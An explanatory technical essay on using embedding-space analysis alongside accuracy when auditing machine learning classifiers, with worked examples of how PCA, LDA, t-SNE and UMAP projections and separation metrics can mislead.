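# Embedding-space analysis as a complement to accuracy in auditing machine learning models

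## What accuracy leaves out and what an embedding shows

Embedding-space analysis is the study of the numbers that a machine learning model computes on the way to an answer. Most models that sort inputs into classes have two parts. An encoder turns each input, such as a chest X-ray, into a long list of numbers called its embedding. A readout, usually a single linear layer, then turns the embedding into one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. An auditor (anyone who checks whether a model is fit for its intended use) can examine only the predictions and scores, or can also extract and study the embeddings.

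Audits usually start with accuracy, the share of test inputs whose predicted class matches the correct label. Accuracy is easy to compute and to compare across models, but it loses information by reducing thousands of results to one number. It averages over groups, and it lets new errors and new corrections cancel out. It also records only which side of the decision boundary an input falls on. The decision boundary is the border in embedding space where the prediction switches from one class to another.

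### Averaging over groups

A model can be 95% accurate overall but only 60% accurate for a group of patients. This happens if, for example, the group makes up 8% of the test set and the model is right for 98% of the other patients. Accuracy can also mislead when a class is rare. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a model that calls every patient healthy is 99% accurate. For this reason auditors often report AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

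Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested in *LatentVerse* whether embeddings of heart recordings and heart scans carry signs of pulmonary hypertension. They did this by training probes on the embeddings. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from frozen embeddings. Few of the patients had the condition, so every probe had high accuracy, and only AUROC was useful for telling which embeddings carried the signal.

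Averaging can even reverse a conclusion about how models will behave under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 chest X-ray models on images from one group of hospital systems and tested them on images from another. Across models, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data had a correlation of 0.86. Yet in a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the new data, the correlation was −0.60, so models that scored better on the original data tended to do worse. The researchers had searched for a subset with a negative correlation, so the result shows that one exists, not that it is typical. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the negative correlation also held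 for models not used in the search and did not appear when the researchers simply picked the most often misclassified images.

### Errors and corrections that cancel

When a model or its inputs change, the change in accuracy equals the share of newly correct answers minus the share of newly wrong ones. If 5% of answers become wrong and 5% become right, accuracy stays the same even though one answer in ten has switched between right and wrong.

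*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) shows that a large language model's accuracy can stay almost constant while its chance of answering individual questions correctly changes. The researchers placed about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless invented words in front of benchmark questions, and asked each question 20 times with the padding and 20 times without. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by 0.0 points, but its chance of answering an individual question correctly rose or fell by 4.3 points on average, after a correction for sampling noise. For the tenth of questions with the largest drops, that chance fell by 19.7 points. The per-question changes were uncorrelated between models, so nobody could have identified the fragile questions by reading them.

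### Which side of the boundary, and nothing more

Accuracy counts a correct prediction the same whether the input lies close to the decision boundary or far from it. Two quantities computed from the model's scores capture some of this difference. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class. The margin is the gap between that class's score and the next highest score.

The margin sets how large a disturbance must be to change the prediction. Felicio (2026) worked this out in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* for models compressed to save memory. Compression shifts the scores slightly, and the model's choice of next token changes only if the shift is towards the boundary and exceeds the margin. At fragile positions, about half of the shifts were away from the boundary. Whether a shift does harm therefore depends on its direction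 and starting point as well as its size.

### Two models with the same accuracy

In a toy example, two models each separate two equally common classes by the sign of a single embedding coordinate, with positive values for class one and negative values for class two. Model A places the classes at +3 and −3, and model B places them at +0.2 and −0.2. Both have 100% accuracy. Then a change in the inputs, perhaps from a new scanner, adds 0.5 to every input's coordinate.

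| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Class positions before the shift | +3 and −3 | +0.2 and −0.2 |
| Accuracy before the shift | 100% | 100% |
| Confidence before the shift | 95% | 55% |
| Class positions after the shift | +3.5 and −2.5 | +0.7 and +0.3 |
| Accuracy after the shift | 100% | 50% |
| AUROC after the shift | 1 | 1 |

The confidence figures assume a standard logistic readout, in which an input at coordinate z has probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of being in class one. After the shift, model B puts every input in class one and gets half wrong. Its AUROC is still 1 because every member of class one has a higher coordinate than every member of class two, and moving the threshold on z from 0 to 0.5 would correct every error.

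The difference between the models was visible in their embeddings before anything went wrong. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two classes was 6 in model A and 0.4 in model B. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, would not have shown this difference, because it ignores the vectors' lengths and the two classes pointed in exactly opposite directions in both models.

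A wide gap between classes does not by itself make a model safe, because the encoder may also turn the same change of input into a larger shift. Suppose model A is model B with the coordinate multiplied by 15. A's classes sit at +3 and −3, as before, but the new scanner now adds 7.5, where it added 0.5 in B. Class two lands at +4.5, accuracy drops to 50%, and the model is 99% confident in each of those errors. A distance of 6 is meaningful only relative to a reference distance, such as the shift that a realistic change of input produces in the same encoder. Models are better compared by the ratio of that shift to the gap between classes, which is 1.25 in both A and B.

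Real networks allow this kind of stretching. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive factor and dividing its readout weights by the same factor changes the shape of the embedding but leaves every output the same. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, proved that such changes, together with duplicated units and units whose effects on the output cancel, can give two networks with the same function nearly unrelated patterns of similarity between inputs. They also built networks that compute different functions but have highly similar patterns. Their proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, and they show that the ambiguity can disappear if only the solution with the smallest weights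 is allowed. An auditor usually has no guarantee that a finished model is that solution.

If an input's nearest neighbours in embedding space belong to several classes, the input probably lies close to the boundary between classes. *NObSP* (2026), which describes a method for splitting a network's output into contributions, reports that these mixed neighbourhoods reliably flag uncertain or wrong predictions. However, neighbours that all belong to one class do not guarantee a correct prediction. When the network was confidently wrong, the neighbours consistently came from the wrong class, which made the error look well supported.

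### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The toy models have a counterpart in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used the term underspecification for cases where one training procedure can return many models with equally good test results. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on clean images barely predicted its score on corrupted ones. On average, any two copies disagreed on about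 16% of the ordinary test images, which their matching accuracies did not show.

A theoretical result in the same paper closely resembles the two-model example. D'Amour and colleagues analysed simple networks with random first layers and constructed a small constant shift of the inputs that roughly tripled one network's error. The shift barely affected an independently drawn network with the same error on ordinary data.

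Shortcuts are one explanation for such differences. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the model is meant to detect. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. That shortcut improves the test score, so any well-trained model is likely to learn it. In other cases, the training data don't determine which features a model learns, and the outcome depends on the random seed. The researchers fine-tuned 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the test. But the correlation between each version's association of professions with women and real employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

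Some of the medical results are weaker. Ten skin-condition models from one training procedure varied more within skin types than overall, but a permutation test attributed most of that variation to small samples, and it looked systematic for only one skin type. However, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model beats another.

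### What practitioners make of embeddings

Some people who work with embeddings have doubts about them as evidence. For *Emblaze*, Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) interviewed nine specialists, most of them working on language, before building a tool for comparing embedding spaces. One industry researcher found embeddings mainly useful for debugging a model that already performed badly. Four others considered the analysis important or even essential, and they formed hypotheses and tested them with whatever code they had available. Even in this group, one person feared that the methods were too "hand-wavy", and two worried that the patterns they saw might not be real. When choosing between versions of a model, most of the nine relied on overall accuracy, although they found it insufficient.

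Nine interviews are too few to show how common any of these views is, but the unease has lasted. In July 2026, Alafrange and colleagues asked three biomedical researchers to try an analysis tool the team had developed. The researchers found it useful, but they could not trace a finding back to the samples behind it, and one could not tell whether the groups on the screen were clusters the software had found or the classes in the data. The team has since added ways to check both.

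### Checks that need only outputs

None of this makes the case for embeddings yet, because accuracy is a weak opponent. Three other checks also go beyond it and need no access to a model's internals:

- Subgroup accuracy is accuracy computed separately for each group, such as each hospital or skin type.
- Calibration is the match between confidence and results: among predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct.
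- Paired predictions compare the answers to the same inputs before and after a change, one by one, and so give the flip rate, the share of predictions that differ.

These checks are strong. D'Amour and colleagues found everything described above from outputs. They also compared two eye-disease models that differed only in their random seed. The models' calibration was almost the same for the four camera types in the training data but clearly different for a fifth. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), on compressed language models, cites evidence that networks can keep high accuracy while their confidence becomes badly wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) points out that flips between right and wrong answers, which require only paired predictions, are as easy to calculate as accuracy. Zhang and colleagues needed only repeated answers from commercial models.

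*Spatial Action Review* (2026) compares versions of an electron microscopy model that answers questions about an image and passes an action to the instrument. Two versions had the same answer accuracy, 50.6% on 753 image regions. Silent failures, in which the answer is correct but the accompanying action is unreliable, made up 38.1% of cases for one version and 29.7% for the other. Checking the model's outputs, both answers and actions, was enough to distinguish the two versions.

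An embedding result should therefore be compared with what the same auditor would have learned from subgroup accuracy, calibration and paired predictions on the same test data. Sometimes those measures would have revealed everything the embedding did, but embeddings may add information in two situations. First, a model can produce normal outputs from a fractured internal representation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes small networks that draw a symmetrical skull yet usually represent its two halves through separate, entangled pathways, and raises the possibility that large models do something similar. Second, subgroup accuracy requires groups that somebody has already labelled. Salaudeen and colleagues avoided this requirement without embeddings, using only a table of which models had classified which images correctly, but they needed hundreds or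 thousands of trained models to fill the table. An auditor with a single model and no group labels cannot use that method.

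## Extracting embeddings and projecting them class by class

An auditor with one model and no group labels can still examine how the model arranges its inputs. The usual starting point is a class-wise projection, which reduces each embedding to one or two numbers and plots each class or subgroup separately. This takes a few lines of code, but the result depends heavily on the layer, the examples and the projection method. A poor choice can hide a real separation between classes or create an apparent one from noise.

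### One vector per input

A deep network computes a new vector at every layer, so the auditor must first choose one. The default is the input to the readout, because everything the model uses to choose a class passes through this vector and the readout only takes weighted sums of it. For an embedding h, class k has the score w_k·h + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant. The gap between the scores of classes a and b is (w_a − w_b)·h + (b_a − b_b), and dividing it by the length of w_a − w_b gives the straight-line distance from h to the boundary between the two classes. Distances at earlier layers have no such fixed relation to the decision, because later layers stretch and bend the space.

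Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *DeepVisualInsight*, made the same choice for a tool that shows how an image classifier changes during training. They split each classifier into a feature function and a prediction function and projected the vectors that the first passes to the second.

Even at this layer, most of the embedding may have no effect on the prediction. With ten classes, the differences between scores depend on at most nine directions. If the embedding has 1,000 coordinates, inputs can differ along the other 991 directions without changing any prediction, and a plot can show striking structure along those directions. Earlier layers are useful for finding where in the network a distinction appears or gets lost. Sivaraman and colleagues list this comparison between layers among ten reasons to compare embedding spaces.

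Many models compute a separate vector for each token of a text or each patch of an image. The auditor should pool these into one vector the same way the model does, whether its readout receives the average or the vector of one special summary token. Averaging can dilute a local signal. Suppose a model cuts an X-ray into 196 patches and a small lesion moves one patch's vector by 10 units. The average moves by only 10/196, or about 0.05 units. If a finding that should be visible is missing from the pooled vectors, the patch vectors are worth checking too. For texts, the auditor should leave out of the average the padding tokens that bring short inputs up to a common length. Otherwise, the plot may sort the texts by length.

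### Standardising and balancing

A coordinate with large values dominates both distances and projections. To prevent this, the auditor can standardise the embeddings by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. But distances then no longer match the geometry that the readout works with, and a coordinate that barely varies, perhaps because it contains only noise, gets the same weight as all the others. In their 2025 review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and 19 other specialists in projection methods warn that preprocessing can substantially alter the picture. It's worth drawing both versions and, if they differ, finding out which coordinates cause the difference.

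The mix of classes in the sample affects the projection as much as the scaling does. If two classes lie 2 units apart and make up shares p and 1 − p of the sample, the difference between them adds 4p(1 − p) to the total variance. That is 1 when the classes are equally common but only 0.04 when one class makes up 1% of the sample. A method that picks out the directions of largest variance is therefore likely to miss a rare class. Drawing the same number of examples from each class prevents this.

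The auditor should also balance the subgroups within each class. If most of the ill patients in the sample come from one hospital, a difference between hospitals will look like a difference between ill and healthy patients. A balanced sample no longer reflects how common each group is, so accuracy computed on it doesn't describe how the model performs in use. The smallest combination of class and subgroup limits the size of the sample, and some combinations may be too small to plot.

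To show each class separately, the auditor fits one projection to the whole balanced sample, then plots each class in its own panel with the same axes. If each class had its own projection, the axes would be unrelated and positions could not be compared across panels.

### Five projection methods

Auditors mostly choose between five projection methods. Three are linear, meaning each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones: principal component analysis (PCA), linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and projection on the class-mean direction, which is the line from one class centroid to another. The other two, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), move points around a plane until their neighbours roughly match those in the full space.

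| Method | Uses class labels | Optimises | Keeps best | Distorts or hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | Variance of the projected points | Large-scale distances | Class differences with small variance |
| LDA | Yes | Distance between class means relative to the spread within classes | Linear separation of classes | Variation unrelated to class; exaggerates gaps when examples are few |
| Class-mean direction | Yes | Distance between two centroids | Position between the two centroids | Spread within classes; exaggerates gaps when examples are few |
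| t-SNE | No | Match between neighbour similarities in the full space and the plot | Nearest neighbours | Gaps between clusters, cluster density, outliers |
| UMAP | No | Match between neighbour graphs in the full space and the plot | Nearest neighbours | Gaps between clusters and cluster density; draws clusters tighter than t-SNE |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It loses the least variance of any linear projection to the same number of dimensions. It is easy to interpret, gives the same result every time and can project new points without being refitted. Auditors have used it to look for patient attributes in the embeddings of chest X-ray models.

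The share of variance that the plotted components account for shows how much a PCA plot leaves out. De Bodt and colleagues projected 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had embedded as 768-dimensional vectors. The first two components accounted for 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a blur. t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same vectors showed clear topics, such as video games and mathematics. For a dataset of mouse brain cells, the first two components accounted for 49.1% of the variance, and the PCA plot clearly showed the three major cell classes.

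### A separation that PCA hides

A projection can keep a high share of the variance and still hide the separation between classes. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. One has variance 100 and no relation to class, and might reflect the brightness of the image. The other has a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class. If the classes are equally common, the variance of this second coordinate is 1² + 0.3² = 1.09. The first principal component is therefore the brightness coordinate, which holds 100/101.09, or 98.9%, of the variance, even though the classes overlap completely on it.

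The two class means are 2/0.3 = 6.7 standard deviations apart along the class coordinate. If the values are normally distributed, a readout that uses only the sign of this coordinate makes about one error in 2,300 inputs. An auditor who looked only at the first component would miss the information that makes the model almost perfect.

Plotting the second component would solve the problem here, but real embeddings can have many directions of irrelevant variation. One more coordinate with variance 100 would push the class coordinate out of a two-dimensional plot. Standardising doesn't reliably help. If we rotate the example by 45 degrees, each coordinate is an equal mixture of brightness and class, with a variance of about 50.5. Dividing both by the same standard deviation only changes the scale, so the first component still holds 98.9% of the variance.

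Irrelevant coordinates can also hide classes when there are many of them, even if their variance is not large. *Discovering a sparse set of pairwise discriminating features in high dimensional data* (2019) describes simulated data with seven classes that are separable in 21 dimensions and identically distributed in all the others. The correlation between distances in the full space and distances in the informative dimensions is proportional to the square root of the fraction of dimensions that are informative, which is about 0.14 when there are 1,000 dimensions in total. PCA and UMAP fail to reveal the classes when the fraction is this small, because distances in the full space mostly reflect noise.

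LDA avoids the problem in the two-coordinate example because it uses the labels. It finds the direction w that maximises the ratio of the squared gap between the projected class means to the projected variance within classes. For two classes with centroids m₁ and m₂ and within-class covariance matrix S, the solution is w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂). Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which each class is widely spread, so in the example LDA picks out the class coordinate almost exactly. With K classes, LDA gives at most K − 1 axes, so two classes give a single axis, which can be plotted as a histogram but not as a scatter plot.

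The class-mean direction is m₁ − m₂. It matches the LDA direction if the classes are equally spread out in every direction, but in this example their spread is very uneven. With 50 examples per class, chance alone makes the two class means differ by about 2 on the brightness coordinate, since 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2. This is as large as the real difference on the class coordinate, so the estimated direction typically tilts by about 45 degrees. Along that tilted line, the true class means are only 0.2 standard deviations apart. Even with 5,000 examples per class, the typical separation is only 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 6.7 for LDA.

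### A separation made of noise

Methods that use the labels can also show a separation where none exists. If two classes of 50 examples each come from the same distribution, with 1,000 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, no classifier can tell the classes apart.

In each coordinate, the difference between the two class means has variance 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Over 1,000 coordinates, the squared distance between the centroids adds up to about 40, so the centroids lie about √40 ≈ 6.3 apart. Each class still has a standard deviation of about 1 along the line between them, so the projected classes appear about 6.3 standard deviations apart, almost as far as the real classes in the previous example. If we draw another 50 examples per class and project them on the same line, the two group means differ only by a sampling error of about 0.2.

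For n examples per class in D dimensions, the false gap is about √(2D/n) standard deviations. Keeping it below half a standard deviation takes 8D examples per class, or 8,000 when D is 1,000. Few audits have that many examples of a rare disease.

*Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) shows the same effect with a different method. It also uses two samples of 50 from 1,000-dimensional noise, but projects them onto a direction found by distance-weighted discrimination, a linear classifier. The samples look clearly separate, and they look just as separate after the labels are randomly shuffled, as long as the classifier is retrained on the shuffled labels.

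LDA does even worse with so few examples. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the matrix S has no inverse, and there are directions along which all members of a class land on the same value. *Sparse Fisher's Linear Discriminant Analysis for Partially Labeled Data* (2015) explains that this "data piling" comes from accidents of the training sample and makes the classifier worse on new data. *High dimensionality* (2019) describes piling as a special case of a broader result. When the number of dimensions is at least the number of examples minus one, some projection can imitate any chosen picture. One illustration projects 62 tissue samples, with 2,000 gene measurements each, to resemble an arbitrary arrangement in which the normal and tumour samples form separate groups.

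Adding a small constant to the diagonal of S makes LDA usable again. Reducing the embeddings with PCA first is another common remedy, but it can discard a low-variance class coordinate that LDA would have found.

Two checks follow from the noise example:

- **Held-out points.** The auditor computes the scaling and the direction on one part of the data and plots the other part. The split should be by patient or speaker, not by image or recording, because two images of one patient are not independent.
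- **Shuffled labels.** The auditor shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure, including the computation of the direction, and records the gap. After several hundred repeats, the real gap counts as evidence only if it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones.

The checks can detect a real difference that is too weak to see in the plot. If the two classes differ by 2 standard deviations along one of the 1,000 directions, the gap in the plot rises only from about 6.3 to 6.6. Gaps from shuffled labels vary around 6.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so 6.6 would usually rank near the top of them. On 50 held-out examples per class, the gap is about 0.6, three times its sampling error, which is strong evidence of a difference. But 0.6 is far below the true 2 because the estimated direction is still mostly noise, so a held-out gap is a conservative estimate of how well the classes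 could be separated.

### How t-SNE and UMAP draw clusters

t-SNE and UMAP don't use class labels, so they can't overfit them, but they have problems of their own. t-SNE first turns distances into similarities. For each point i, it gives every other point j a similarity proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two points. The width σ is different for each point, and t-SNE sets it so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity. t-SNE then places all the points in a plane, where similarity is proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), and moves them to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities. The penalty is large when close neighbours end up far apart and small when distant points end up close together. Nearest neighbours therefore tend to survive, while the distances between clusters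 mean little.

The adjustable width also removes differences in density. Points in a sparse cluster get a larger σ than points in a tight one, so the two clusters look similarly dense. *t-viSNE* (2020) includes an example with three five-dimensional clusters whose different densities are clear in a PCA plot. The tool it describes uses colour to show density in t-SNE plots.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that you can't tell from a t-SNE plot how well separated the clusters are. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies all of a point's similarities by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ²). The factor cancels when t-SNE scales the similarities to sum to one, so the plot doesn't change. With a large enough C, all the points are almost equally far from one another, yet t-SNE can still draw the clusters as perfectly separate. The researchers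 built such an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original's. Both datasets had the same ranking of neighbours, so the clusters in the impostor's plot reflected real structure in its data, but they were far less separated than they looked.

Some of their other results matter for audits because they concern small groups of unusual points. The researchers proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the rest, however far away it really is. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary records, while PCA kept most of them apart. Adding a single point can also hide clusters. When the researchers sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall mean, the two clusters were no longer visible in the t-SNE plot.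 This happens because in so many dimensions the mean is closer to most points than their neighbours are. A similar attack added 220 points to language-model embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles and halved a standard score of how well the five topics separate in the plot.

Some of these examples are adversarial, and ordinary data may not necessarily behave like them. Bergam and colleagues also cite proofs that t-SNE shows clusters that are well separated in the full space, and note that its invariance to an added constant may help filter out noise. So a t-SNE plot is reasonable evidence about which points are neighbours, but poor evidence about the size of a gap.

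UMAP connects each point to its nearest neighbours and keeps connected points close together in the plot. De Bodt and colleagues explain that it differs from t-SNE mainly by attracting neighbours more strongly, which makes clusters more compact. In tests by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP also plotted the impostor dataset as clear clusters, although it moved them around. Adding a single point disrupted the plot less than it did with t-SNE.

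### Why repeated runs are not enough

Both methods start from a layout that can depend on a random seed, so it is sensible to run them several times. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, and measured how much each plot differed from the first after rotating and scaling them to match. Stability varied widely between datasets. On a simple dataset of circles, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run, even though the settings stayed the same.

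More worryingly, runs with different seeds were almost identical on a three-dimensional cloud of pure noise, and all of them showed dense and sparse patches that the distribution doesn't have. UMAP was fitting random variation in the sample, which was the same in every run. Changing the seed can reveal that a pattern is unreliable, but a pattern that appears with every seed may still be false.

Nylund and colleagues therefore recommend changing the data as well, by adding noise or leaving out some of the points before each run, and then plotting each point's median position. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false structure with little effect on standard measures of projection quality, but larger amounts damaged local detail. They tested only UMAP and only at its default settings, so an auditor should also vary the perplexity or the number of neighbours. They didn't test whether people draw better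 conclusions from the combined plots.

### How often people misread these plots

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers that present visual analysis methods or systems. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Two researchers recorded what each paper used its projections for and compared this with earlier evidence about what each method preserves. They judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances, cluster densities or the separation between classes. The papers often used them for those comparisons anyway, and 44% of the 136 papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

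Auditors most often want to see the separation between classes, and the review notes that people commonly look for it when they use a projection to explain a classifier. The review counted unsuitable uses, not wrong conclusions, so it doesn't show how often readers were misled. It also classed about half of the uses of PCA as unsuitable.

A user study by Xia and colleagues, cited in the review, provides more direct evidence. Participants identified clusters best with t-SNE and UMAP but compared distances more accurately with methods such as PCA. They also spotted outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, which seems to conflict with the fraud example. This is probably because the two studies tested different things. t-SNE can leave a stray point visibly outside a cluster, but it doesn't show how extreme the point is, and a group of similar outliers can look like an ordinary cluster. The fraud example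 is more relevant to an auditor looking for a small group of unusual patients.

Scientists outside computer science make similar mistakes. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretation was common. In many of the papers, researchers used the plot as an improvised statistical test, concluding that their measurements could distinguish groups that looked separate. In a study of 42 turmeric samples, PCA failed to distinguish three species, and the researchers then reported success with a method that uses the species labels. The second result may well be correct, but the noise example shows why such a separation must be tested on held-out samples before it counts as evidence.

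A misread plot can also do harm outside research. Nylund and colleagues describe the criticism of a US project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers. The project published a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race, and the plot's neat clusters seemed to imply that race is biologically determined. De Bodt and colleagues point out that such a plot may place a person with parents from different continents inside one cluster, even though the person's genes lie between two.

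People who work with embeddings know about some of these problems. All nine specialists whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed had used projections such as t-SNE or UMAP. One pointed out that a messy plot doesn't necessarily mean a bad model. Another found t-SNE useful mainly when the model had already learned what the specialist wanted, because otherwise the plot showed a mixture but not the reason for it.

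### Colouring the points and testing the pattern

Once the points are in place, the auditor can colour the same plot in four ways:

- True class shows which classes overlap.
- Predicted class shows where the model switches from one answer to another.
- Correctness shows whether errors lie along the borders between classes or gather in one place.
- Subgroup shows whether, for example, the images from one scanner form a region of their own.

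A compact group of errors deep inside the wrong class is often the most useful find. It may come from wrong labels, a shortcut or a type of patient that the training data lacked. Yang and colleagues combine two of the colourings, using the true class for each point and the predicted class for the background. If cats are red and dogs are brown, a cat that the model takes for a dog is a red point on a brown background. To colour the background, their tool has to convert every position in the plane back into a full embedding, which it can only do approximately, so the model's actual prediction for each point is a useful check.

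A projection adds information beyond subgroup accuracy and a confusion matrix only if the points' position in it matters, for example if most confusions between two classes fall in one small region.

The auditor then needs to test any such pattern in the full embedding space. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) warns against taking UMAP plots at face value. If two classes seem to overlap, the auditor can train a linear probe on the full embeddings and measure its AUROC on held-out data. In the brightness example, the probe would be almost perfect even though the first principal component showed no separation between the classes.

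When a projection shows an apparent island, the auditor can check its points' neighbours in the full space. In *Linking Robustness and Generalization*, Kotyan, Chen and Vargas (2024) rank each point's neighbours by distance in that space and record the rank of the first one from another class. Low ranks throughout a class mean that it is scattered or mixed with others. They propose this partly because comparing models by their t-SNE and UMAP plots is subjective. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Classes are Not Clusters* that a single class can form several separate clusters in the original space, so a scattered class isn't necessarily a fault of the projection or the model.

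The results of these tests belong next to the plot. For PCA, the caption should give the share of variance on each axis. For a projection that uses labels, it should give the held-out gap and the range of gaps from shuffled labels. For t-SNE or UMAP, it should give the settings, the number of runs and a measurement from the full space. The caption should also give the number of plots the auditor looked at, because looking at more plots makes a chance pattern more likely. If 20 principal components have no relation to a subgroup and the auditor tests each of them at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

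## Measuring how classes are arranged in the full embedding space

Several measures describe how classes are arranged in the full embedding space. They can give conflicting results for the same embeddings because they include different kinds of variation.

### Scatter, silhouette and NC1

The simplest measures compare how spread out each class is with how far apart the classes are. Within-class scatter, Σ_W, is the average covariance matrix of embeddings around their own class centroid. Between-class scatter, Σ_B, is the covariance matrix of the class centroids around their overall mean. The trace of each matrix (the sum of its diagonal) is a total variance, so the ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) is high when classes are wide relative to the distances between their centroids.

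Each example has its own silhouette score. If a is the example's mean distance to the other members of its class, and b is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other class, the score is (b − a)/max(a, b). A score near 1 means that the example is much closer to its own class than to any other, and a score near 0 means that it is about equally close to its own class and another. Examples with negative scores are closer to another class than to their own, so their labels are worth checking.

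NC1 comes from research on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

- NC1: the embeddings of each class shrink towards their centroid.
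- NC2: the centroids spread out until all of them are equally far apart. With ten classes, the cosine between any two centroids, measured from the overall mean, is then −1/9.
- NC3: the readout's weights for each class line up with that class's centroid.
- NC4: the readout chooses the class with the nearest centroid.

The usual formula for the first property, with K classes, is

NC1 = (1/K) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

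where Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, which inverts the matrix only along directions in which the centroids differ. A lower value means stronger collapse. There are at most K − 1 such directions, and NC1 ignores the spread of the classes along all others. Multiplying the whole embedding by 15, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B, leaves NC1 unchanged, but rescaling individual units can still alter it.

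Two earlier examples show how these measures go wrong. In one, a brightness coordinate kept PCA from showing well-separated classes, and in the other, both classes were made of the same noise in 1,000 dimensions.

| Measure | Almost perfectly separable classes | Identical classes made of noise |
|---|---|---|
| tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) | about 100 | about 100 |
| Mean silhouette | below 0.05 | about 0 |
| NC1 | 0.045 | about 0.05 |

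None of the three measures clearly distinguishes a nearly perfect embedding from a useless one. In the first example, the within-class variance is 100.09 and the between-class variance is 1. In the second, the within-class variance is about 1,000 and the between-class variance is about 10 (6.3²/4), because the centroids are 6.3 apart by chance.

The silhouette and NC1 fail in opposite ways. The silhouette uses distances between examples rather than centroids, so noise doesn't create a false gap, but the brightness coordinate dominates those distances and hides the real one. Brightness doesn't affect NC1, which is low for the real gap (0.09/1, divided by two classes, or 0.045) but almost as low for the accidental one (1/10, divided by two, or 0.05).

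Shuffling the labels resolves the problem for NC1. Shuffled labels give about 0.05 again in the noise example, but in the brightness example, with 50 examples per class, they usually give a value hundreds of times higher than 0.045. A low NC1 is therefore evidence of separation only if it is well below the values from shuffled labels.

All these measures need true class labels, as *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) points out for neural collapse. The data a model receives in use is usually unlabelled. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) avoids both embeddings and labels by measuring how much the cosines between the readout's weight vectors vary. This can replace the embedding measures only to the extent that the weight vectors have aligned with the class centroids.

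### How many directions a class fills

Two classes can have the same scatter but very different shapes. The participation ratio measures the number of directions in which a class varies substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the class's covariance matrix, meaning its variances along its principal components, then

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

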